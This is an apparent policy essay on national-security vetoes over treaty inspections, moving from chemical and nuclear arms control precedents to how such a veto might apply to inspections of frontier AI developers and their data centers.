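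John Walker, an arms control specialist at the Foreign Office, described the lessons of the government trials to a workshop in Washington in May 2002. His first lesson for hosts, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), was that "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided." He added that the access should have limits and that hosts had to prepare the site carefully. He advised hosts to be open wherever they had nothing to hide, because this made inspectors more likely to believe them elsewhere. But when hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected that someone was leading them.

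Walker's first lesson is strong evidence against the need for a veto, because the Ministry of Defence had run the trials and had its own secrets to protect. It is weaker evidence about what the inspectors could learn. "Some form of access" might be a brief look from a doorway, which could protect a secret but leave the inspectors unsure what the building was for. Tucker thought that inspectors were unlikely to find anything as clear as a filled chemical shell, but might notice a pattern of discrepancies. A host that restricts access in many places makes such a pattern harder to see.

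The trials may also have influenced British policy. In July 1991 a member of Parliament asked whether Britain still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, replied that "intrusive" inspections were essential but did not repeat the phrase (Hansard, 1991). That month Britain joined the United States in proposing new rules on challenge inspections. The final treaty gives hosts considerable control over access but no right of refusal, which is consistent with the lessons Walker drew from the trials.

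By 2002 at least eight countries, including India, Pakistan and Brazil, had held trials, all with teams of about ten people. The workshop's organizers imagined an inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex that would need 30 inspectors. A host would need many more escorts to watch a team of that size, so the trials may have made managed access look easier than it would be at a large site.

### What the American trials exposed

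American trials produced more worrying results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, studied several mock inspections at industrial plants and sensitive government sites, including nuclear and rocket-motor production facilities. It found that inspectors could easily learn classified information, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994).

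#### The herbicide plant

One trial inspection took place in September 1990 at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, that made a phosphorus herbicide. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the plant worked and whose task was to collect as much useful business information as he could. He worked out part of the production process from the equipment and the plant's records. A report for the National Security Council, apparently about the same trial, said the managers believed the inspection had compromised important technology for handling materials.

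The Clinton administration told the committee that the test was unrealistic because the engineer had two and a half days to concentrate on spying, with no ordinary inspection duties and looser supervision than the rest of the team. These are reasonable objections, but a real challenge inspection can last 84 hours, a day longer than he had, and a professional spy might do better. The more useful finding is that he relied partly on records, which a host can withhold. Officials later advised companies to restrict access to sensitive records, cover control panels, limit where inspectors could take samples, train their staff and escort the inspectors.

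#### The rocket propellant plant

In the most troubling experiment, testers collected samples only outside a plant that made rocket propellant. Laboratory analysis still revealed classified ingredients, including oxidizers, binders and the chemicals that control how fast the propellant burns. Covering equipment would not have prevented this. Kathleen Bailey, a Livermore researcher who opposed ratification, cited the result as proof that inspectors could learn military secrets if samples left the site for analysis.

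The administration replied that the treaty's safeguards had largely dealt with the problem, although some risk would always remain. But the host's right to limit the analysis of samples applies only inside the perimeter, and inspectors may take samples just outside it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that officials tended to ignore this difference. It concluded that inspectors would probably learn some classified or proprietary information, at least from monitoring the perimeter.

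The propellant experiment is the best evidence that a chemical inspection can expose a secret unrelated to chemical weapons. But Congress had a narrower remedy than the veto. The ban on sending samples abroad keeps them out of foreign laboratories that could run the full range of tests Bailey feared. The inspectors' field instruments are also limited. Smithson described instruments that gave a "yes" or "no" depending on whether they detected a chemical on the treaty's lists, and complained that governments had "dumbed down" the equipment. Such an instrument would reveal little about a propellant, but it could also miss a nerve agent that was not in its database.

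Neither measure would stop an inspector from taking a sample secretly. Bailey thought hosts would find this virtually impossible to detect or prevent, and only keeping the inspectors away would remove the risk. But if traces of a secret propellant settle on the ground outside the fence, a foreign agent might be able to collect them even without a treaty, and the veto would not prevent that.

### The Pentagon's readiness program

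The Pentagon relied on preparation to protect its secrets. Its Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program kept a database of government facilities and more than 11,000 defense contractors. By 1994 the On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the program, had spent nearly 5,000 working days preparing for the Convention through at least 118 exercises and mock inspections, including 35 full mock inspections.

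Under the agency's plan, once the OPCW named a site, staff would look it up in the database and alert the people in charge. The agency would tell policymakers what needed protection and which perimeter would best suit the site. Military quick-reaction teams would help local commanders prepare. At military sites, the agency would also escort the inspectors and check their equipment. All of this had to happen quickly, because the government might have only 12 hours' notice.

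Private companies got less help. Defense contractors had to pay for the agency's escorts, and companies without defense work could not get them even if they paid, though they could ask other departments for escorts. The Senate Intelligence Committee feared that companies left to protect themselves would overspend and still be less secure. It urged Congress to let the agency escort inspectors at any site whose owner asked, free if funds allowed, and recommended a second database for companies outside the defense program.

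These gaps matter most for a company whose sensitive work the government does not know about. The committee warned that officials might not be able to find the owner of an unfamiliar private plant in time. The veto legally covers such a plant, but a President who knows nothing about the site has little basis for deciding that an inspection would threaten national security. Better records would help the President use either managed access or the veto.

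The United States had already hosted many inspectors under its arms treaties with Moscow. The committee presumed that a substantial share of Russian inspectors and escorts would be intelligence officers, yet it found no sign that past inspections had seriously compromised classified information. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which later took over hosting inspectors, counted 340 OPCW visits and inspections at the Defense Department's chemical weapons sites by January 2003. Inspectors knew about these declared sites in advance, so the visits are a weaker test than a sudden request to see a secret aircraft plant.

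More than four years after Congress passed section 307, the agency stated in the same account, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), that parties "do not have the right to refuse a challenge inspection". This suggests that the officials who prepared sites for inspectors did not base their plans on refusing them, though it does not prove that the Pentagon would have opposed a veto in an emergency.

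### Rooms that Washington would not open

American officials thought some places were too sensitive for inspectors. When the Senate Intelligence Committee asked whether the government would deny access if necessary, the administration answered that access to "portions of certain U.S. facilities" would be unacceptable on national security grounds. It said it would restrict access only as a last resort, and would then offer inspectors another way to resolve the suspicion. The US National Authority would decide case by case.

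This may differ little in practice from Walker's lesson that every building can be opened to some extent, although it sounds stricter, because both governments planned to admit inspectors and control what they saw. The administration gave its answer in 1994, before anyone had proposed section 307, and even its worst case involved closing only parts of a facility to inspectors.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence went further, interpreting the treaty as effectively letting the United States deny access to "much or all of a facility" to protect national security. That interpretation is too broad if it means keeping inspectors outside the perimeter altogether. But Congress didn't need section 307 if the committee was right, and in any case the administration had asked only for the power to close parts of a site.

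The American position in the negotiations also counts against the veto. According to the administration's answers to the committee, American negotiators opposed letting other governments block an inspection and argued that managed access already protected sensitive sites. Congress later gave the US president the power to refuse inspections, a protection that American negotiators had told other countries they did not need.

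Managed access might still fail in a few cases. A small secret laboratory might be a single room that officials could neither clear nor cover in five days. At another site, the secret might be its purpose, which inspectors could guess from the layout, power supply or staff. None of the published trials proves that managed access would work in such cases, but they do suggest that such cases are rare. Section 307 is not limited to them.

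### The US Additional Protocol

The IAEA did agree that the United States could refuse its inspections. The agency's inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civil nuclear material to make them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they missed a secret Iraqi weapons program, parts of which were close to sites they inspected. In 1997 the agency therefore approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can adopt to give inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites.

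The American version, signed in June 1998, adds two provisions to the full model text. Article 1.b, the national security exclusion, lets the United States deny the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance" and to the locations and information associated with them. Article 1.c lets the United States instead admit inspectors to such places under managed access. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) explains that the United States does not declare the sites and activities it excludes. If the agency later asks to visit an excluded place, the United States can refuse without breaking the agreement.

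The United States has "sole discretion" over what to exclude, according to *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*, a 2004 news report from the Arms Control Association. Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official, told senators that the exclusion allowed the government to "deny access to IAEA inspectors anytime, anyplace". The exclusion is nearly as broad as section 307. The word "direct" narrows it a little, but the IAEA has no way to challenge an American decision.

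#### Why other countries accepted it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their civil nuclear industries, but exempts the recognized nuclear powers. During the negotiations in the 1960s, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would raise their companies' costs and expose commercial secrets, while American competitors escaped both. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the offer was critical in persuading Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

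Non-nuclear countries made a similar request in the 1990s, urging Washington to accept the new protocol voluntarily. Even with the exclusion, they got more than the treaty entitled them to, though less than equal treatment. They also had little reason to worry about what the exclusion would hide, because the United States may legally have nuclear weapons, so a secret weapons laboratory in New Mexico would not be a violation. Susan Burk, a State Department official, told the Senate that inspections in the United States served a "political purpose" by showing support for the system.

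The committee also claimed that the American promise was critical to the success of the Model Protocol. The figures only partly support this. The American signature may have encouraged other countries, but by March 2004, before the United States had ratified its own protocol, 81 countries had signed protocols and 39 had brought them into force.

#### The Senate's conditions and later use

In March 2004 the Senate consented to the protocol with two conditions and eight understandings. The first condition in the U.S. Senate's resolution required the President to certify, before ratifying, that regulations on the use of the exclusion would follow agreed principles and be in force within 180 days of ratification. The President also had to certify that the government would have rules for managed access. The second condition set the same 180-day deadline for assessing how vulnerable sensitive sites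 were. The President later made the certification required by the first condition, in a text published by The American Presidency Project.

Congress required far more preparation here than it did for the chemical veto. In 2006 it also passed a law to carry out the protocol, which barred the agency from inspecting Defense and Energy Department sites of direct national security significance. Like section 307, that law is a domestic restriction on inspections, but it stays within an exemption the agency had accepted.

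The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol* noted that ratification took more than four years after the Senate vote. The protocol entered into force in January 2009. Before then, the United States told the agency it intended to make "full and repeated use" of the exclusion and managed access. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often it has done so, because the government can exclude a site simply by leaving it off a declaration.

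The agency's earlier inspections in the United States are better evidence that the two sides could work together. From 1993 to 2004, all of them took place at American request and covered nuclear material the military no longer needed. Linton Brooks, who ran the US agency responsible for the nuclear weapons laboratories, said in *Oral Statement by Linton Brooks* (2004) that the Energy Department had long experience of hosting inspectors while protecting secrets. The United States chose these inspections, so they do not show how it would respond to an unwelcome request.

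### Restricted areas under the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a closer comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its ban on all nuclear explosions applies equally to every party. It has not entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Governments have rehearsed its inspection rules but never used them in a real inspection. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes an exercise that American and Russian specialists held in October 1998 at Snezhinsk, a closed Russian city with a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) mentions later exercises and one planned for 2025.

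Under the nuclear test ban treaty, a country that suspects a secret test can request an inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it within 96 hours. Approval takes 30 of the 51 members, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. A country with many allies therefore has a much better chance of avoiding an inspection under the test ban. China wanted a higher threshold than a simple majority, and the negotiators settled on 30 votes near the end of the talks.

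The host must accept any inspection the Council approves. The inspection area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometers, and the host can declare restricted-access sites within it. Each site can cover at most 4 square kilometers, and all of them together at most 50. The sites must have clear boundaries and be at least 20 meters apart, so the host cannot join them into one large closed zone.

Inspectors can place equipment up to the boundary of a restricted site, the most protected kind of area, and look at all the open ground inside. They must try to finish their work from outside. If they can credibly show that this is impossible, the host has to admit some of them for specific tasks, though it can cover sensitive equipment.

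These rules suit nuclear tests better than chemical weapons. An underground explosion can cause aftershocks and release radioactive gases that inspectors can detect from a distance, but a small chemical weapons plant may leave no trace outside its walls. The 700-acre complex in Tucker's workshop covers less than 3 square kilometers, so a single restricted site could enclose all of it. A chemical treaty that copied the test ban's approach would need to keep restricted areas much smaller, perhaps to a fixed number of rooms or buildings.

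### Agreed exemptions and the American veto

The three arrangements differ most in what the host has to offer inspectors and what it risks by keeping them out.

| | Section 307 | US Additional Protocol | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The President | The United States, at its sole discretion | The Council approves the inspection; the host chooses the restricted sites |
| What it covers | Any facility in the United States | Activities of direct national security significance, with related places and information | Up to 50 square kilometers within the inspection area |
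| What the host must offer instead | Nothing | Nothing, though it can choose managed access | Work up to the boundary, a view of open ground and limited entry if necessary |
| What keeping inspectors out costs | A breach of the Convention | No breach, but possible political criticism | No breach within the limits; refusing the whole inspection would be one |

The Additional Protocol shows that other countries will sometimes accept an exemption almost as broad as section 307. They knew about that exemption before deciding whether to join the system, and could weigh it against what the United States was offering. The United States enacted section 307 after it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the other parties had no chance to ask for limits or for something in return.

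Consent was easier to get because the nuclear exclusion protects weapons work that the United States is allowed to do. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no party may have chemical weapons, so a site closed to inspectors could hide a serious violation. Other governments would probably have rejected a similar exclusion for chemical inspections. The test ban is a better guide to what countries might accept when they all have the same obligations. It lets hosts restrict access only to limited areas and still gives inspectors a way in.

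An agreed exemption is also harder for other countries to expand on their own. The Model Additional Protocol contains no national security exclusion, so a non-nuclear country that accepted the model text cannot claim the American exclusion. The test ban treaty gives every host country the same allowance. Section 307 sets no common limit, and India wrote its own version with different grounds for refusal.

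A government that negotiates an exemption from a treaty with equal duties usually has to give its rivals the same exemption. If the United States had negotiated one to protect a secret aircraft from chemical inspectors, Iran and Russia could also have lawfully closed their own military plants to inspection. Congress avoided this in Section 307 by giving the power only to the American President, but the section has no legal force against the other parties.

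## What the same veto would cover among AI developers with defense work

If Congress put the wording of section 307 into a law on AI inspections, the President could keep inspectors out of any American building where a company trains or runs an advanced model, whether or not the company has a defense contract. Several leading developers do have one, and in 2026 the government claimed a national security interest in the research of a company whose contracts the Pentagon had canceled.

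### Who does defense work

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025), which is the most the Pentagon may spend on it, so the four companies together may have received much less than $800 million.

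Anthropic was already doing classified work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks and in the national laboratories, and the first to build custom models for national security customers. Agencies used its model, Claude, for tasks such as intelligence analysis and simulation. Fortune (2026) reported that, under a 2024 deal, the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated the secure platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

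In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, the startup Reflection, and Oracle (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). SpaceX had taken over xAI in February. The agreements allow "lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). They cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handles information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, the tier above it (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). The Pentagon left Anthropic out because of a dispute over restrictions on military use (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026).

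Cloud providers own many of the buildings that AI inspectors would want to enter. Since December 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which covers work from unclassified to top secret. They also rent computing power to AI developers, so inspectors checking a purely civilian training run might have to enter a defense contractor's building.

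Most of the secrets in this work probably belong to the customer agencies: the documents they give the model, the questions they ask, and any custom version trained on classified material. The underlying model is often available to the public.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February 2026 the President ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 4. It then canceled its contracts with the company, began removing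 Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that she found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's label of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority left it to the President and the Secretary of War to weigh such risks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply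 chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The dispute suggests that a company's status as a defense contractor is a poor basis for a veto. A veto on inspections of Pentagon contractors would have covered Anthropic in January 2026 but not that summer, although the same data centers would have been just as useful to a spy.

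A boundary around particular work would be more stable. Amodei (2026) argued in a statement of March 5 that the Pentagon's label applied only when customers used Claude "as a direct part of" their Pentagon contracts, and that they could keep using it for everything else. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this narrow interpretation, but a veto limited to classified work would need a similar boundary.

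The two rulings also suggest that courts might defer to a president who vetoed an AI inspection. The appeals court deferred to the government even though the supply-chain law set conditions the government had to meet, and section 307 sets hardly any. Lin's ruling depended on evidence that officials were punishing a company for its opinions. Refusing an inspection would seldom look like punishment, because most companies would rather not be inspected.

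### The words of section 307 applied to an AI company

Congress would have to replace the opening phrase about eliminating chemical weapons with the aim of the AI treaty, such as preventing dangerous training runs. The new phrase would restrain a President who wanted to hide a forbidden training run, but not one who wanted to protect an ordinary data center.

"Any facility" would cover data centers, research offices and chip warehouses. The words "in the United States" would leave out an American company's data center in Norway or the Persian Gulf, where the local government would decide whether to admit inspectors.

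The power to deny "a request to inspect" a facility might not cover every kind of AI inspection. Inspectors could ask for computer logs or test a model over the internet without entering a building. To block those checks, a President would have to argue that examining a facility's records amounts to inspecting the facility, or ask Congress for broader wording.

The phrase "may pose a threat" would give the President the most freedom, because officials could claim that an AI company's product is itself a military secret. For a chemical plant, they have to explain how an inspector with a sampling kit could learn one.

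### An example with three data centers

Suppose a developer trains its models in Ohio, Texas and Virginia, with 100,000 AI chips at each site. In Virginia, 2,000 of those chips are in a locked hall, where they run a classified system for an intelligence agency on a separate network. Another country suspects that the developer did a larger training run than it reported, and asks for an inspection of all three sites.

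Under the wording of section 307, the President could refuse all three.

| Site | Possible reason for refusal under section 307 | What a rule limited to classified rooms and systems would close |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Inspectors might learn about the classified system | The locked hall, its network equipment and its records |
| Texas | The agency uses a version of a model trained there, so its weaknesses are sensitive | Nothing, unless classified records are stored there |
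| Ohio | Engineers with security clearances work there, or the model is a national asset | Nothing, unless classified records are stored there |

The reason for refusing an inspection in Virginia is strong if managed access cannot protect the hall. The reasons for refusing in Texas and Ohio are much weaker, but the President would need to find only a possible threat and would not have to publish the reasoning.

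Under the narrower rule, inspectors could check 298,000 of the 300,000 chips, or more than 99 percent. They could check two thirds of the chips if the President refused access to the whole Virginia site but opened the other two, and none if the President refused access to all three.

The narrower rule would still leave the locked hall as a possible hiding place, but inspectors could limit that risk from outside. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the hall's 2,000 chips should draw about 4 megawatts. Running 20,000 chips would take about 40 megawatts, and a meter on the hall's power supply would show the difference. The same training would also take at least 50 times as long on 2,000 chips as on 100,000, so a run that took two months in Texas would take more than eight years in the hall.

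Power readings could reveal when the agency was busiest, so the host might give inspectors only the highest reading for each week. That would be enough to check the hall's size.

The rule would also need a limit on how much space a government could classify. Otherwise the developer could keep inspectors out of more halls by inviting the agency to rent them. The test-ban treaty deals with a similar problem by limiting the area of restricted sites, and an AI rule could limit the number of chips or the electricity supply.

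The classified system may not be in any of the developer's training centers. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Amazon and Palantir. A company with that arrangement could do a good deal of defense work and still open every training hall to inspectors, apart from any classified records its staff kept there. Section 307's wording would still let the President close those halls to inspectors.

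### How AI facilities differ from chemical plants

A chemical plant's pipes, tanks and waste give clues to what it makes. AI chips can switch in moments from answering customers' questions to simulating a missile, and they look the same doing either. An inspector walking through a data center would probably learn less about its secrets than the engineer who worked out part of the production process at the Monsanto herbicide plant. The inspector would also learn less about whether the company was obeying the treaty.

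Inspectors might need to examine logs, software or the model itself to find out what the chips had done, which could expose the information the host wanted to protect. OPCW inspectors can use instruments that show only whether a listed chemical is present. AI inspectors would need a similar tool, such as one that confirmed the size of a training run without revealing the data or methods. Without one, a government would have a better reason to restrict computer access than to keep inspectors out of the building.

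The greatest secret in the building is usually the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's design together make up the entire working model. A thief who copied the weights would have the finished product, whereas someone who stole a chemical formula would still have to build a plant. But nobody can memorize the weights by looking at a rack of chips. The host could remove most of the risk of theft without refusing the inspection by forbidding inspectors to connect their own devices and searching the inspectors for storage drives on the way out.

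A chemical company can put its military production in a separate building. An AI developer can keep classified data separate too, but its civilian and military customers often use versions of the same model. If the President could refuse an inspection to protect "a model the military uses", the veto would cover any site where the company stored the weights. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX all supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so the veto could cover much of the American AI industry.

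The same engineers may also work for both commercial and defense customers. An engineer whom inspectors interviewed about a commercial training run might know about classified work. The government could send a security officer to the interview and put some subjects off limits, so this overlap is a weak reason to refuse the whole inspection.

### Security claims without a defense contract

In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated two of Anthropic's commercial models, Mythos and Fable, as security risks in themselves. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that could let users find unknown software flaws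 and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos rule, and it eventually lifted the restrictions.

This order matters for inspections because an international team would include foreigners. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, everyone on a team inspecting the United States would be foreign. A President who had recently required a license for any foreigner to use a model could easily claim that foreign inspectors near its weights might threaten national security.

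The order's legal basis was doubtful, however. The *Harvard Law Review* essay pointed out that American export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, and that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Giving an inspector the weights probably would count as one, so an escorted walk past the machines would be much easier to defend under those rules. Section 307 doesn't make this distinction, so a President could refuse both.

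The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, made a broader claim that autumn. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration asked them to pause this work. VandeHei was unsure whether all three had done so. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cited two anonymous sources who said they had. The sources said Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had been holding back since October.

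Anthropic's case best shows how the veto could cover more than defense contracts. The Pentagon had canceled its contracts with the company months earlier, and an appeals court had just upheld the label that kept the company's model out of defense work. The NSA still treated Anthropic's research as a matter of national security. A veto limited to defense contracts would not cover this research, but section 307's wording would let the President refuse an inspection to protect it.

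The cryptography work could also make an ordinary count of computing power sensitive. According to VandeHei, the companies thought they might be able to break encryption with enough computing power. An inspector who saw how many chips were working on the problem, and for how long, could tell a foreign government how seriously a company was trying. The President would have a plausible reason to withhold a detailed breakdown. The company could still give inspectors the total, which would reveal much less.

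The NSA has considered going further. Reuters reported that the agency had shown the companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research. If the government kept a company's own scientists from seeing their results, it would be very unlikely to show those results to foreign inspectors.

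This evidence is limited because the NSA asked for a pause in research and did not refuse an inspection, and Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would become formal requirements. Codebreaking may also be unusual. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. But VandeHei also reported that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the government's interest extends beyond codebreaking to the models themselves.

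Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. If he is right, refusing an inspection might protect a mathematical discovery for only a few months. That could still be valuable if banks and governments needed the time to replace weak encryption.

### Links between Chinese companies and the military

China could make the same argument about its own developers. Its policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. That duty gives officials a reason to claim that inspecting any AI company, even one that is not a military contractor, might expose a state secret.

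American accusations would make the claim easier to defend. In January 2025 the Pentagon put Tencent, which runs the WeChat messaging app and develops AI models, on its list of Chinese military companies. The same month, the Commerce Department restricted exports to the AI developer Zhipu, saying it was helping to modernize China's military. Both companies disputed the decisions. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, another leading developer, was assisting Chinese military and intelligence operations.

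These accusations come from a rival government and do not prove that any particular data center does military work. But if China cited national security to refuse an inspection of Tencent, it would be awkward for Washington to object, because Beijing could point out that the Pentagon itself called Tencent a military company.

The risk that inspectors would steal model weights would often be a weaker reason for refusal in China than in the United States, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The Chinese government would have to justify a refusal by citing other secrets, such as unreleased models, training methods, military data or how many chips a company had obtained. The number of chips might be especially sensitive because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and inspectors might find some that a company had acquired illegally.

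A rule limited to classified rooms and systems would prevent either government from closing a whole company to inspectors. It would be harder to apply in China, where outsiders know less about military contracts and could not easily tell whether a locked hall belonged to the army. The chip limit and power meter from the Virginia example would help there too, because inspectors could check the size of the hall without knowing who used it.

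## Whether partners in an AI treaty would accept such a veto

Other governments would probably reject an unlimited American veto over inspections in a draft treaty limiting AI training. They might accept a narrower exemption that protected classified rooms, left inspectors another way to check them and applied to every party. This is a forecast, because as of December 2026 no binding AI treaty with international inspections exists and there is no public sign that governments are negotiating one.

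### AI diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced both after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and China's State Council confirmed them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The talks, on the technology's risks and benefits, are called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

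On November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims for the next summit. According to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, he wanted the United States and China to build a channel for risk warnings and compare their standards for testing models, but he did not ask for inspections.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails. But neither side has explained how the military promise will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Inspectors would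 struggle to check it anyway, because it depends on what officers do with a system in a crisis, not on what is in a data center.

The two governments are also still competing hard. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A treaty that capped training would limit that lead. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

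European governments have come closer to asking for outside checks. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had called for pacing the most advanced models a few days earlier, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). An oversight body could test a model without visiting the building where a company trained it, so the leaders' call is not a demand for inspections like the OPCW's. Xi also urged safeguards at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). No American, Chinese or European leader is publicly known to have offered to open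 AI data centers to foreign inspectors.

Lawyers outside government want to move faster. Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) calls for urgent international efforts to regulate AI, and Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) proposes limits on development that independent auditors could check. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), however, argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis.

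In a crisis, frightened governments would be less willing to let anyone refuse an inspection. But they would also have little time to work out how to protect each site's secrets, and officials who have not done that work will want a blanket power to refuse.

### The case that partners would accept a veto

Many governments have already kept defense out of an AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention requires parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence". A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided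 that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The EU's AI Act likewise exempts systems that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes.

This precedent supports a negotiated exclusion better than it supports a veto, because all the parties agreed to the exclusion in advance and it applies to all of them. They also lost little by leaving defense out. The convention has no international inspectors, so no government gave up access to another's sites, and China took no part in the negotiations. A treaty against dangerous training runs would achieve little if a government could escape it by moving the run to its defense ministry.

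A better argument is that every major power would have something to hide. American, Chinese, British and French officials all have military systems they would not want a foreign team to examine, and a mutual veto would protect those systems. In the test-ban talks, China wanted inspections to be hard to start, so Beijing might welcome an American proposal for a veto, as long as China got one too.

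Other countries also tolerated section 307, the chemical veto, without leaving the Convention or suspending their duties under it. Governments that tolerated a veto they had never agreed to might agree to one openly. But no President used the clause, and other governments had little reason to suspect that the United States was secretly making new chemical weapons while it destroyed its old ones. Under an AI treaty, the United States would be one of the two countries that everyone else most wanted to inspect.

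#### What the Senate would demand

The last argument for acceptance is that partners might have to choose between a treaty with a veto and no treaty. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted against it, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. An administration could credibly tell its partners that senators would not let foreign inspectors into the buildings of the country's most valuable companies unless the United States had some way to refuse inspections.

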